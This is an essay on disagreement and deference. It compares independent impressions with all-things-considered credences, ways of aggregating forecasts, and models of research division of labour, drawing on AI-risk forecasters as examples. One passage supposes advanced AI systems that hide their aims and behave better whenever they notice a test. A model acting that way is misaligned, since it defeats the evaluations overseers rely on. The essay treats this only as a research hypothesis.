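In *Independent impressions* (2021), Michael Aird, who has worked on existential risk, describes how he keeps track of his own impression separately from his all-things-considered belief. He tries to feel comfortable reporting the impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is reporting. He bases his decisions on the all-things-considered belief.

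Aird's impression is that humanity may be more likely to end up in a permanent dystopia than to go extinct, and that such dystopias deserve more attention than they get. Few people who have thought hard about existential risk share this impression, so he moves partway toward the more common view. He then uses the adjusted belief to choose both his research and his career, whereas Sumner bases his research on his own view and would defer to others only on policy. So people who agree on keeping two estimates can still disagree about which one should decide what they work on.

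A reader of *Independent impressions* defended Sumner's approach, arguing that if everybody works on what seems important to them, the spread of projects will roughly match the spread of opinion, but if everybody acts on much the same compromise, too many may crowd into the most popular area. The reader added that people understand their own views in more detail, so if they act on those views they are less likely to pursue a garbled version of somebody else's. Aird accepted the second point but doubted the first, because people have different skills. Suppose Alice thinks project X matters most and Bob thinks project Y does, but Alice would be much better at Y and Bob at X. If they respect each other's judgement, both may prefer to swap projects.

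Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, faced a similar question as a newcomer to AI safety. People had told him that he needed an "inside view", meaning his own worked-out account of why the problem is real and what would help. He wrote in an essay that he wasn't convinced this would bring him closer to the truth, since he could easily find several people who were cleverer than he was and had thought about the problem for longer, and average their beliefs. He thought an inside view was much more useful for doing good research, because a researcher needs a detailed picture of the problem to make many small daily decisions well, such as which results to pursue and which oddities to ignore.

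Nanda gives the example of ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer's all-things-considered view might give each of them a 10% chance of being right. But she will get more done if she picks one, adopts that person's whole outlook and works on their agenda, even though it is probably the wrong one. The outlook she adopts is closer to Fleisher's endorsement, or to a working conviction, than to an independent impression, since she may have picked it at random. Nanda says he defers a lot on big decisions.

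Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, uses invented figures to show how deferring to an expert without understanding her reasons can make research less useful. In his example, Bob asks Alice, an expert, what to work on, and she says "robustness", meaning that AI systems should keep behaving well in unfamiliar conditions. Her answer leaves out most of her reasons, so if Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve the wrong kind of robustness and might have a 1% chance of producing anything useful. On a topic he has thought through himself, his chance might be 50%. He should choose his own topic unless Alice's is at least fifty times as valuable, even if he would bet that hers matters more. Shah adds that the answer can change if Alice is there to supervise.

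A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that two estimates may not be enough. He reported that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, usually distinguished an "inside-view model" from a "belief", and that Nate Soares did so often. He then proposed dividing the move from model to belief into three stages. The first is the answer a person's model gives. The second is her private all-things-considered signal, in which she allows for flaws in the model and for how often similar predictions have failed. In the third, she also counts what her peers think. The middle stage is easy to miss, because a person can move far from her model without deferring to anyone.

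### Forecasts published in pairs

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, publishes estimates of this kind, though they concern how soon powerful AI will arrive rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a computer model's results alongside the forecasters' all-things-considered views. One milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for this was late 2030. His own median was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar correction to an earlier model and later judged that the correction was right.

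Lifland adjusted the model's forecast for what follows the automated coder in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task, would arrive within three years of the coder. He raised this to 60% because the model left out the possibility that AI could speed up the design and production of computer hardware. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept his model's median date for the coder but widened the range on both sides.

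In August 2026 the group published new figures, which assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote with Brendan Halstead, gives Halstead's model results as a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo moved his date forward by a month.

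Most of these changes belong to the middle stage of the MIRI commenter's scheme. Lifland and Halstead distrust their model based on their own reasoning, and don't cite the opinions of people who disagree with them. When Kokotajlo defers to others, he does so earlier, in choosing the model's inputs. One input is how quickly AI is speeding up engineers' coding. Kokotajlo calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months instead, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the growth was slower.

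In the simple version of the model, that choice adds six months to Kokotajlo's "model output". He assumes that AI now doubles engineers' speed and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain over unaided speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his chosen rate and 15 at the rate he calculated. The extra six months come from other people's opinions, so anyone who recorded the output as his independent impression would also be recording part of Lifland's.

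An earlier pair of estimates differs far more. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with superforecasters and subject experts. The organizers put participants' answers about computing costs and similar matters into a model built by the research group Epoch. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. The model gave 65% with the experts' inputs, and the experts gave 16% when asked directly.

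The superforecasters hadn't built the model or agreed to its assumptions, so the gap doesn't measure how far they deferred to others. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, or they may not have noticed what their own answers implied. A person's independent impression is hard to identify if her detailed judgements imply one figure and her overall judgement is another.

### Working out a compromise

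A researcher needs a way to combine estimates to reach an all-things-considered credence. Suppose two camps put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%, close to where the two groups in FRI's adversarial collaboration finished. She could take the weighted arithmetic mean, multiplying each probability $p_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding the results, where the weights sum to one.

$$\bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

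With equal weights this gives 10.05%. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. She would raise each camp's odds to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and convert the product back into a probability.

$$\bar o = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{\bar o}{1+\bar o}$$

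Here the odds are 0.25 and about 0.001. Their product is 0.00025, and the square root of that is about 0.016, which gives a compromise probability of 1.6%. The two rules give results that differ by a factor of six for the same pair of opinions.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one camp is right and a researcher can't tell which. Suppose one surveyor says that a building has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says the chance is one in a trillion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in a million, which would make the building safe enough to sleep in. But if there is an even chance that the first surveyor is the competent one, the risk is about 25%, and the building is too dangerous to enter. *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports the arithmetic mean with the example of someone who can't tell which of two experts to trust when one says 10% and the other 1%. The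 arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The AI Futures forecasters also use an arithmetic average when they combine three rival methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if everyone weighs the same evidence but makes random mistakes about its strength. Such mistakes tend to multiply the odds, so one person's threefold overestimate cancels out another's threefold underestimate.

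The geometric compromise also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both camps see a result that they agree is four times as likely if the danger is real. The first camp goes from 20% to 50%, and the second from 0.1% to 0.4%. The geometric compromise is then 6%, whether she combines the new figures or updates the old compromise. The arithmetic mean of the new figures is 25%, but updating the old mean gives 31%.

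The 31% makes sense because the first camp thought the result more likely than the second did, so that camp earns some trust when the result appears. Updating the average accounts for this by raising the camp's share of the weight from 50% to 61%. Supporters of the geometric mean count it as an advantage that their rule gives the same answer in either order, but it does so only because it leaves the weights alone.

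Both results also depend on the weights and on whom she includes. In this table, 10% is the median answer from the AI Impacts survey, and 50% is the median from the audience at the Harvard event.

| Estimates combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.1%, equal weights | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| 20% and 0.1%, with double weight on 20% | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| 20% and 0.1%, with double weight on 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
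| 20% and 0.01%, equal weights | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 20%, 10% and 0.1%, equal weights | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1%, equal weights | 20.0% | 6.8% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if the skeptics say 0.01% instead of 0.1%, because the high estimate supplies nearly all of the total. The same change cuts the geometric mean by two-thirds, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. This sensitivity is a drawback for estimates of catastrophe, because people seldom think hard about the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand.

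Neither mean works when people hold different pieces of evidence. Lewis borrows an example from Finney in which somebody tosses two coins and shows one to each of two people. Both see heads, and each reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Any average of their answers is 50%, but together they can work out that both coins are heads, because either of them would have said 0% after seeing tails. Forecasting researchers sometimes allow for scattered evidence by "extremizing", or pushing the combined figure further from 50%. One suggested method multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.73, which would turn the 1.6% above into less than 0.08% and put it below the skeptics' estimate. That would be a strange conclusion, because the two camps have mostly read the same arguments.

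The geometric mean of odds has the better record on forecasts whose outcomes are known. *Aggregating forecasts* cites Satopää and colleagues for the empirical case and Allard and colleagues for the theoretical one. The rule beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large comparisons, though in one of them the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves did better still. An experiment from 1978 found little difference between the rules, perhaps because they give similar results for moderate probabilities. For forecasts of 30% and 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives 39.6% and the arithmetic mean gives 40%.

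These tests don't settle which rule to use for AI catastrophe, because choosing between 1.6% and 10% would take many resolved questions about similarly rare events on which forecasters had disagreed as widely. The reasons people disagree are a better guide. FRI's two groups seem to hold competing views of how the world changes, which favours an arithmetic mean between the groups. People within a group share most of a view but weigh its parts differently, so the geometric mean looks better there. A researcher who took this approach and trusted both groups equally would end up near 10%.

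### Deciding whose opinion counts

Equal trust is a strong assumption. Adam and Beatrice can check their past answers about trees, but nobody has a comparable track record on AI catastrophe. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral student who studies such estimates, describes the difficulty of choosing whom to defer to. AI safety researchers know the arguments, but they chose the field because they were worried, and working in it may have biased them. Many other AI researchers dismiss arguments they don't seem to have examined. The student put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance that it would then cause permanent catastrophic harm between 0.1% and 95%.

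AI Futures Project gives another reason not to rely on experts. In a 2023 survey, AI academics' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These milestones are similar enough that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

People should judge one another's reliability by something other than whether they agree. One of Lewis's critics said that he would stop treating AI researchers as his peers on AI risk once he had heard their weak arguments about it. Lewis replied that a crank can do the same. Someone who thinks he has refuted a theorem can decide that the mathematicians who disagree are fools, and then nobody will be able to correct him. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought it was often impossible to judge reliability independently of the question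 in dispute, because working out who is reliable on a question can require knowing a good deal about it.

Lewis accepts that rival groups of experts can be hard to rank. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Someone who couldn't follow the physics might still have asked whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or which group a government with access to both had believed. The first test doesn't help much with AI, because weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap between FRI's two groups.

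He also suggests that a person use her own judgement to break a question into parts, then defer on each part to whoever knows it best. The astronomers who once called space travel impossible knew how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but rocket scientists knew better whether anybody could produce it. For AI risk, one might ask machine-learning researchers how well current methods control a system's aims, and forecasters how quickly governments react to a new danger. This makes better use of each group's knowledge than a single average does, though the researcher's own view still affects the result through her choice of parts.

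If none of this helps, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. That rules out being 95% sure of catastrophe or 99.9% sure of safety, but it may rule out little else, as the doctoral student's range shows.

### Errors that everybody shares

A compromise can also be wrong because everyone in it makes the same mistake. Lewis points out that when people's errors are independent, the average of a hundred estimates has about a tenth of the typical error of one. But this changes quickly if the errors are related. If $\sigma$ is one person's typical error, $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's errors, and $n$ is the number of people, then the typical error of their average is:

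$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten estimates has 74% of one person's typical error and the average of a hundred has 71%, so the other ninety people add almost nothing. AI risk researchers' errors are probably related, like those of the logic team when everyone fails to solve the same problems, so asking more researchers won't reveal a blind spot they all share.

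The defenders' best answer is that a researcher who trusts only herself doesn't escape the shared error. She read the same papers as her colleagues, so her estimate probably contains that error and a private one, and averaging at least reduces the private one. She can also correct for a shared bias she knows about, as Lewis does with religion. He puts the chance that God exists at 10%, although most people believe in God, because believers mostly didn't reach that view independently. He also gives less weight to philosophers of religion, since believers are more likely to take up the subject. A researcher could likewise give less weight to the safety field because it attracts worried people, and to FRI's skeptics because the organizers chose them for their low estimates.

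Each correction requires judging how people came to their views, which Lewis admits begins to resemble ordinary reasoning about the question. He also admits that someone could adjust the corrections to get the answer she wanted. Two researchers who both claim to defer could easily end up with estimates of 2% and 20%.

He falls back on the record of people who don't defer. Some mavericks turn out to be right, but he thinks even the most admired of them are wrong more often than not when they disagree with experts. Laboratory studies give him some support. A review of experiments on five kinds of task found 45 studies in which people made too little use of what they learned from others, and only four in which they made too much. But the tasks were far simpler than forecasting the effects of AI, and the participants had much less reason to doubt the other people's competence.

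## One credence, with research direction as a separate choice

There is a good case that a researcher who has worked out an all-things-considered credence should stop using her other estimate. On this view, a person has only one credence in any claim, and she uses it for bets, advice and her own plans. She can use it to choose her research too, as long as she also considers how much each project would achieve.

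### Credences and bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that the strength of a person's belief is the extent to which she would act on it. He thought feelings were a poor guide, because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if she doubted it enough.

In another of Ramsey's examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. The surer he is, the less far he will walk to ask. Suppose taking the right road instead of the wrong one is worth $g$ to him, the detour costs him $c$, and he is only just willing to make it. The cost must then equal what he expects to lose by guessing, which fixes his credence $p$ in the road he favours:

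$$c = (1-p)\,g, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{c}{g}$$

If the wrong road would cost him two hours and he would walk at most 12 minutes to ask, his credence is 90%.

Suppose a researcher says her credence in some claim about AI that can be checked in 2030 is 50% for research and 10% for everything else. If she acted on both, she would pay €50 for a ticket that pays €100 if the claim comes true, and sell an identical ticket for €10. She would lose €40 whatever happened. People who keep two estimates avoid this loss because they bet only on the second. On Ramsey's account, only the second is therefore their credence.

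A researcher can bet on extinction, even though nobody could collect winnings afterward, by borrowing €100 now and promising to repay more in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. Leaving aside interest, she breaks even by promising €111 if her credence in catastrophe is 10%, and €200 if it is 50%. The largest sum she would agree to repay shows which credence she acts on.

People sometimes act as if a claim were true without being confident of it, as when a builder budgets for the highest possible bills. One set of credences is enough to explain this, since she only has to weigh how likely high bills are against how much harm they would do.

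Defenders of two estimates can accept much of this. Barnett holds that an inclination is not a second credence, because it leaves out part of the evidence. It can still be useful to other people. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explains why in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), using a standard example from economics. A bag holds either more red marbles or more blue ones. People take turns to draw three in private and announce which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but the three people before her have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so his marbles and hers together are either evenly split or mostly red. She therefore says red too, and the others don't learn that she drew mostly blue. A group can settle on the wrong colour in this way, even when all the marbles drawn would, if pooled, favour the right one.

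Laboratory groups make roughly this mistake. They do better when some people ignore the earlier announcements and go by their own marbles, because later participants then learn something. They would do better still if everyone announced their marbles. Likewise, a researcher with only one credence can tell colleagues what her own arguments and tests suggest, and even put a number on it, without acting on that number.

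### Choosing what to work on

A sprinkler engineer spends her career on fires, though she thinks any given building will probably never burn down. She doesn't need a separate credence about fire when she designs sprinklers. Her work is worthwhile because sprinklers do a lot of good in the few buildings that catch fire.

The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing a research project. Every project has a premise, a claim that has to be true for the work to matter. A researcher should multiply her credence in the premise by the difference her own work would make if the premise is true, and pick the project with the highest result:

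$$p_j \times \big[s_j(n_j+1) - s_j(n_j)\big] \times v_j$$

For each project $j$, $p_j$ is her credence in the premise, $n_j$ is the number of people already working on it, $s_j(n)$ is the chance that $n$ people solve the problem, and $v_j$ is the value of a solution. The term in square brackets is her marginal contribution, how much she raises the chance of success.

Suppose her credence is 10% in a catastrophic picture of AI, on which advanced systems will seek power, and 90% in a rival picture, on which the main dangers are fraud and accidents. Each picture has one central problem, and the two solutions are equally valuable. If each researcher has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem she works on, then $n$ people solve it with probability $1 - 0.9^n$. Two people already work on the catastrophic picture and 30 on its rival. The next researcher would add

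$$0.1 \times (0.9^2 - 0.9^3) = 0.0081$$

by joining the two, and

$$0.9 \times (0.9^{30} - 0.9^{31}) \approx 0.0038$$

by joining the 30. She should work on the catastrophic picture, although she thinks it is nine times less likely to be true, because she would make more than twice the difference there.

The next table shows how the first 32 people could have divided themselves up. The last column gives the chance that they solve the problem that turns out to matter.

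| Working on the catastrophic picture | Working on its rival | Chance of solving the problem that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 86.9% |
| 2 | 30 | 88.1% |
| 6 | 26 | 88.9% |
| 16 | 16 | 81.5% |

The best division has six people on the catastrophic picture. If people arrived one at a time and followed the rule, the first 21 would join the rival, the 22nd would be the first to take up the catastrophic picture, and they would end up with this division. They could all have a credence of 10%, so a field can cover both pictures without anyone disagreeing about the risk.

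A researcher who has chosen the catastrophic picture will spend her days reasoning as if it were true. She doesn't need a second credence for this either, because her credences include conditional ones, about how likely one thing is if another is true. She might think there is a 10% chance that advanced systems will hide their aims, and a 70% chance that, if they do, they will behave better whenever they notice a test. She uses the 70% to design the test and the 10% to decide whether it is worth building. Much of the conviction researchers show in their work may just be several years of reasoning from a supposition. Nanda's newcomer, who adopts one researcher's whole outlook, could be doing the same thing.

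The rule also sets a point at which to give up, which Fleisher's account lacked. If two colleagues are working on the catastrophic picture and 30 people on its rival, the next researcher should choose the catastrophic picture as long as her credence in it is above about 5%. If those two leave for the rival, her own work matters more, so she should persist alone until her credence drops below 3.3%.

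In practice she has to guess every number. If the catastrophic problem is so hard that each researcher has only a 1% chance of solving it, joining the two people who work on it adds 0.001, and she should choose the rival. If instead solving the catastrophic problem is worth ten times as much as solving the rival's, she should choose it even at a credence of 0.6%. A skeptic from FRI's project, whose credence is 0.12%, would need to think solving it is worth about 44 times as much.

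Even with a single credence, she still has to decide how to combine opinions. Estimates of 20% and 0.1%, close to those of FRI's two camps, average about 10% by the arithmetic mean but only 1.6% by the geometric mean of odds. The 5% threshold falls between these averages, so she would choose the catastrophic picture if she used the first and its rival if she used the second. She would have the same problem with two estimates, unless she chose what to work on based on her independent impression.

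### Credit and the division of labour

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific field could divide its labour sensibly. Suppose theory A has an 80% chance of being true and theory B has a 20% chance. If every scientist works on the likelier theory, nobody works on B, and the field has no alternative ready if A turns out to be false. Kitcher thought ambition could help, because credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, and each person has less chance of being first on a crowded project. A scientist who wants the credit may therefore prefer an unlikely theory that few others are working on.

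Michael Strevens developed the idea in 2003. As Fleisher explains it, Strevens looks for the number of people $n$, out of a total of $N$, who should work on the first of two projects to maximize

$$s_1(n) + s_2(N-n)$$

where each success function now allows for the chance that the theory is false. Strevens shows that scientists will move toward the best division if each receives a reward in proportion to her marginal contribution. This depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra person adds less than the one before. It might not hold for a project that achieves nothing until it has a laboratory and 20 staff. Strevens thinks that scientific prestige does roughly follow people's contributions, and he and Kitcher both believe that the custom of crediting the first discoverer helps to spread scientists out.

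How well the custom does this depends on the numbers. In the example with two pictures of AI, suppose everyone who works on the right problem is equally likely to solve it first. A researcher has a 2.8% chance of getting the credit if she joins the 30 people on the rival picture, and a 0.9% chance if she joins the two on the catastrophic picture. If she wants credit, she will choose the rival, where her work adds less than half as much. She would keep preferring it until it had about a hundred people, because as the group grows, her marginal contribution shrinks almost to nothing but she still has a share of the credit. Credit is also hard to award for preventing a catastrophe, since if nothing goes wrong, people may never know whether a particular safety method was the reason.

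Fleisher objects that a scientist shouldn't have to want fame to do what is best for her field, and that career rewards tempt people to cheat. His formula for endorsement therefore rewards marginal contribution directly, and it uses a single credence function throughout. Someone who wants only one credence can accept his arithmetic and most of his advice, and doubt only whether choosing a project involves a special attitude such as endorsement.

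If everyone shares a single credence, all 30 people working on the rival picture can make the same calculation, see that they would achieve more on the catastrophic picture, and switch at the same time. To avoid this, they need to know one another's plans or have a funder who pays for some projects of each kind. A field whose members sincerely disagree will spread out somewhat without planning, but its opinions will match the best division of labour only by luck.

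### How a community can give up too early

Kitcher's solution requires some scientists to work on theories they expect to fail. Zollman considers this a kind of "epistemic impurity", and he looked for conditions under which all scientists could work on the theory they think best without the field abandoning a good one. His model has become the main formal argument that research communities need more conviction than the shared evidence justifies.

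*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, by Zollman, begins with four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each tests the treatment she thinks is superior, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which have a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

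Each result multiplies everyone's odds by two-thirds. After the researchers share both results, their credences fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment. Further work on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never find out they were wrong. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have been about 56%, and she would have run another test. Sharing made her better informed, but it also ended the research that could have corrected the mistake. Suppose the research continues for as long as anyone still favours the new treatment, and every test has the same 60% and 40% chances. If the four share everything, they will all eventually abandon the better treatment 44% of the time. If nobody shares anything, the two researchers who started on it will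 both abandon it only 30% of the time, though the other two will never hear about its successes.

Zollman's full model, which he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, has the following steps:

1. Each researcher starts with a random credence, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. She gives whichever treatment she favours to a batch of patients. The old one works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but as far as she knows the figure could equally be 49.9%.
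3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her credence by Bayes' rule.
4. The process repeats until everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

Zollman compared a ring, where each researcher hears only from two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. He also tried a wheel, a ring with one member connected to all the others, and ran each version 10,000 times. The ring most often settled on the better treatment, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring succeeded about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%.

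A run of unlucky results in the ring discourages only a few people, and the others continue testing. In groups of six, Zollman found that disappointing results made four times as many people switch treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one. But good results also spread slowly in a thinly connected group. Across every possible network of up to six people, the more reliable networks tended to be slower.

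In this model, researchers who hold on to their own views protect the group only if those views lead someone to continue the tests. Each researcher already acts on something very like an independent impression. They count one another's results as evidence, but they ignore one another's opinions and infer nothing from a colleague's choice of treatment. Even so, the group can abandon the better treatment.

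### Hard problems and easy ones

Zollman believed that the order of the three networks did not depend on the numbers he put into the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of numbers and found that the benefit of sharing less is often too small to detect. For ten researchers with batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points when the new treatment works 51% of the time. The advantage disappears once the treatment works 52.5% of the time, because the tests then show clearly enough that the treatment is better.

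Larger groups also have less to gain from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network settles on the better treatment 99.12% of the time, and the ring does so 100% of the time. But the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few fields would wait about a hundred times as long to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

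Sharing less helps only when learning is hard, which happens when the group is small, the batches are small or the two options are nearly the same. If the options are nearly the same, a mistake doesn't matter much. In Zollman's original version, a field that wrongly keeps the old treatment loses one success per thousand patients. The model therefore shows the danger of premature agreement most clearly in cases where a mistake does little harm.

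AI catastrophe seems hard to learn about for a different reason. The two pictures of the future differ greatly, but researchers have little direct evidence about systems nobody has built. That resembles a study with small batches, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that smaller batches increase the ring's advantage. Still, they think such models match any real community loosely at best, and their results made them less confident that the effect is common. Laboratory experiments offer some support for the effect. In several that Zollman reviews, groups searching for the best solution to a difficult puzzle sometimes did better when members could see less of one another's work.

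Rosenstock and colleagues say it would be odd to hide data from researchers when data are scarce. They would prefer to have some people keep investigating both options, or to require more evidence before a field accepts or drops a theory. Then everyone could learn from every result without the whole group giving up after a few bad ones. Hiding results may also be dangerous when some participants have an interest in the outcome. They cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some researchers only want to win others over to their side, and well-connected groups did better. Since AI companies employ many of the people who study their systems, this is a reason to share more results.

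### Stubbornness, bias and planned exploration

A group can also keep testing an option because its members are hard to persuade. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, gives some of the researchers in his model extreme starting beliefs. Suppose two people both expect a treatment to work 60% of the time, but one is as confident as if she had seen ten patients and the other as if she had seen a thousand. If the next ten patients all fail to improve, the first lowers her estimate to 30% and the second to 59%. A group of people like the second is therefore much less likely to abandon a good treatment after a little bad luck.

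Extreme beliefs help a group if its members share everything, and limited sharing helps if their beliefs are moderate. But when Zollman combined extreme beliefs with limited sharing, the researchers never agreed, and some stayed with the worse option indefinitely. He concluded that disagreement is useful to a field only while it is temporary. The camps in the AI debate, which barely moved toward each other in eight weeks of argument, may already disagree more than is useful in his model.

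Confirmation bias, the habit of neglecting evidence against one's own view, has similar effects. In models by Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor, a mild bias makes groups more likely to find the better option because people stick with their choices longer, but a stronger bias splits the group into factions that learn only from evidence they already agree with. Zollman warns that all such ways of maintaining disagreement slow a field down, and that some tend to polarize it.

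Researchers can also vary their work without being biased. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled people who usually choose the option with the best record but try the other one a fixed fraction of the time. If they rarely explore, sharing less still helps the group. If they explore often, the complete network does better than the ring, because people keep producing evidence on both options and everyone can use it. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with groups of eight, the ring did better when people explored 5% of the time and the complete network did better at 35%. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize.

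People who explore in this way never have to believe in the option they are trying. But whoever tests the less promising option usually gets worse results, while the whole group learns from them. Individuals who look only to their own success are therefore likely to explore too little. Stubborn people don't notice this disadvantage because they think they have picked the better option. Anyone who wants the same research from people with accurate credences will have to pay for it, through grants for unpopular projects or secure jobs for those who take them on.

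### Whether a field needs conviction

In Zollman's original model, a researcher tests the new treatment if her credence in it is above one half and drops it otherwise. Only her beliefs can change what she works on, so the group can't have varied research without varied beliefs. Real researchers can test a treatment without believing it is better. In the four-person example, the most optimistic researcher ends up at 46%, and one more good result would take her back to 56%. She now thinks the old treatment is slightly more likely to be better, but another test may well be worth running because it could change her choice of treatment for years to come. Counting the value of that information would give her a reason to continue without being stubborn.

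Real disputes also support the case for conviction. Fleisher describes a study by Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt (2013) of the argument over *Homo floresiensis*. Researchers had found the remains of very small humans in a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some thought they belonged to a new species, and others thought they were modern humans with a hereditary disorder that affected their growth. De Cruz and De Smedt argue that the disagreement improved the research. Each side looked for new evidence that might convince the other and re-examined the old evidence and assumptions its opponents relied on. Each also had to answer objections it would probably have overlooked if everyone had agreed.

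That is a believable account of how opponents make each other work harder. But with only one case and no comparison group, nobody knows what a less combative field would have discovered with the same bones and funding. We also can't tell from it how confident the researchers needed to be. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the bones belonged to a new species could have measured them just as carefully, provided she wanted the hypothesis to be tested fairly.

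The philosopher Catherine Elgin worries that people who give up contested claims will have too little left to reason from. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* recounts her example of Jack, a palaeontologist who comes to believe in conciliation and stops accepting any claim that his equally competent colleagues dispute. He soon has few premises to work with. If all palaeontologists did the same, the field would have hardly any theories to develop or test. Elgin concludes that when the evidence is unclear, a community may do better if experts on both sides keep accepting their own views and act on them in their research.

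Jack can give a disputed claim 45% credence, work out what would follow if it were true, and look for those consequences. He loses premises only if he refuses to reason from anything he doesn't accept, and scientists routinely reason from suppositions. Elgin's argument is about acceptance in Cohen's sense rather than belief, so it gives Jack no reason to raise his credence.

The models and the case study mostly support having varied projects and researchers who stay with them through some bad results. A field can get both without a second credence, by choosing projects for their marginal value and funding them for long enough. Conviction may still make people better at the work, but the one-credence rule can treat this as a difference in productivity. If a researcher would achieve three times as much working on the catastrophic picture because she finds it absorbing, the minimum credence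 at which she should choose it falls from 5% to about 1.7%.

But that increase in productivity might depend on believing the picture. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* cites experiments in which groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups with an appointed devil's advocate. If few people can work as productively on a theory they think is probably false, a field may depend on members who are more confident than the evidence justifies. They would then carry that overconfidence into their other decisions, because on Ramsey's account they have only one credence.

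## The case for acting on one's own view

Steadfast philosophers think a researcher who keeps her own estimate when able people reject it isn't overconfident if she has read the evidence correctly. They argue that other people's mistakes give her little reason to change her estimate. She can then use it for her research, her advice and her private plans alike.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

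In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Kelly considers two people who are equally intelligent and careful, have studied the same evidence, and come to opposite conclusions. Conciliators see no relevant difference between them, so they think each should give the two opinions equal weight, as a stranger would. Kelly replies that the two may differ in how well they judged the evidence this time, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a particular game. The one who judged it better can think the other is wrong this time while still regarding him as her equal.

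Kelly also doubts that it matters how many people hold a view. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a scholarly dispute, the survivors would all agree, but their case would be no stronger. He then imagines a world in which philosophers who in our world disagree about a puzzle all happen to find the same side more convincing. He thinks a student who had studied every argument should reach the same answer in both worlds. This second example is less persuasive because, unlike the tyrant's survivors, the philosophers agree because they have thought about the puzzle. A student who might have misjudged the arguments learns something from their agreement.

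Kelly also argues against counting the same evidence twice. Insurance companies charge teenagers more because teenagers are, on average, reckless drivers, but a company that could watch one teenager drive would no longer need to know her age. Kelly tentatively suggests that a colleague's opinion may likewise be useful only to someone who hasn't seen the evidence behind it. Lewis, in his case for deference, accuses people who don't defer of double counting. Who is right depends on how well people read evidence. Someone who read it perfectly could ignore other opinions, but someone who often misreads it needs them as a check.

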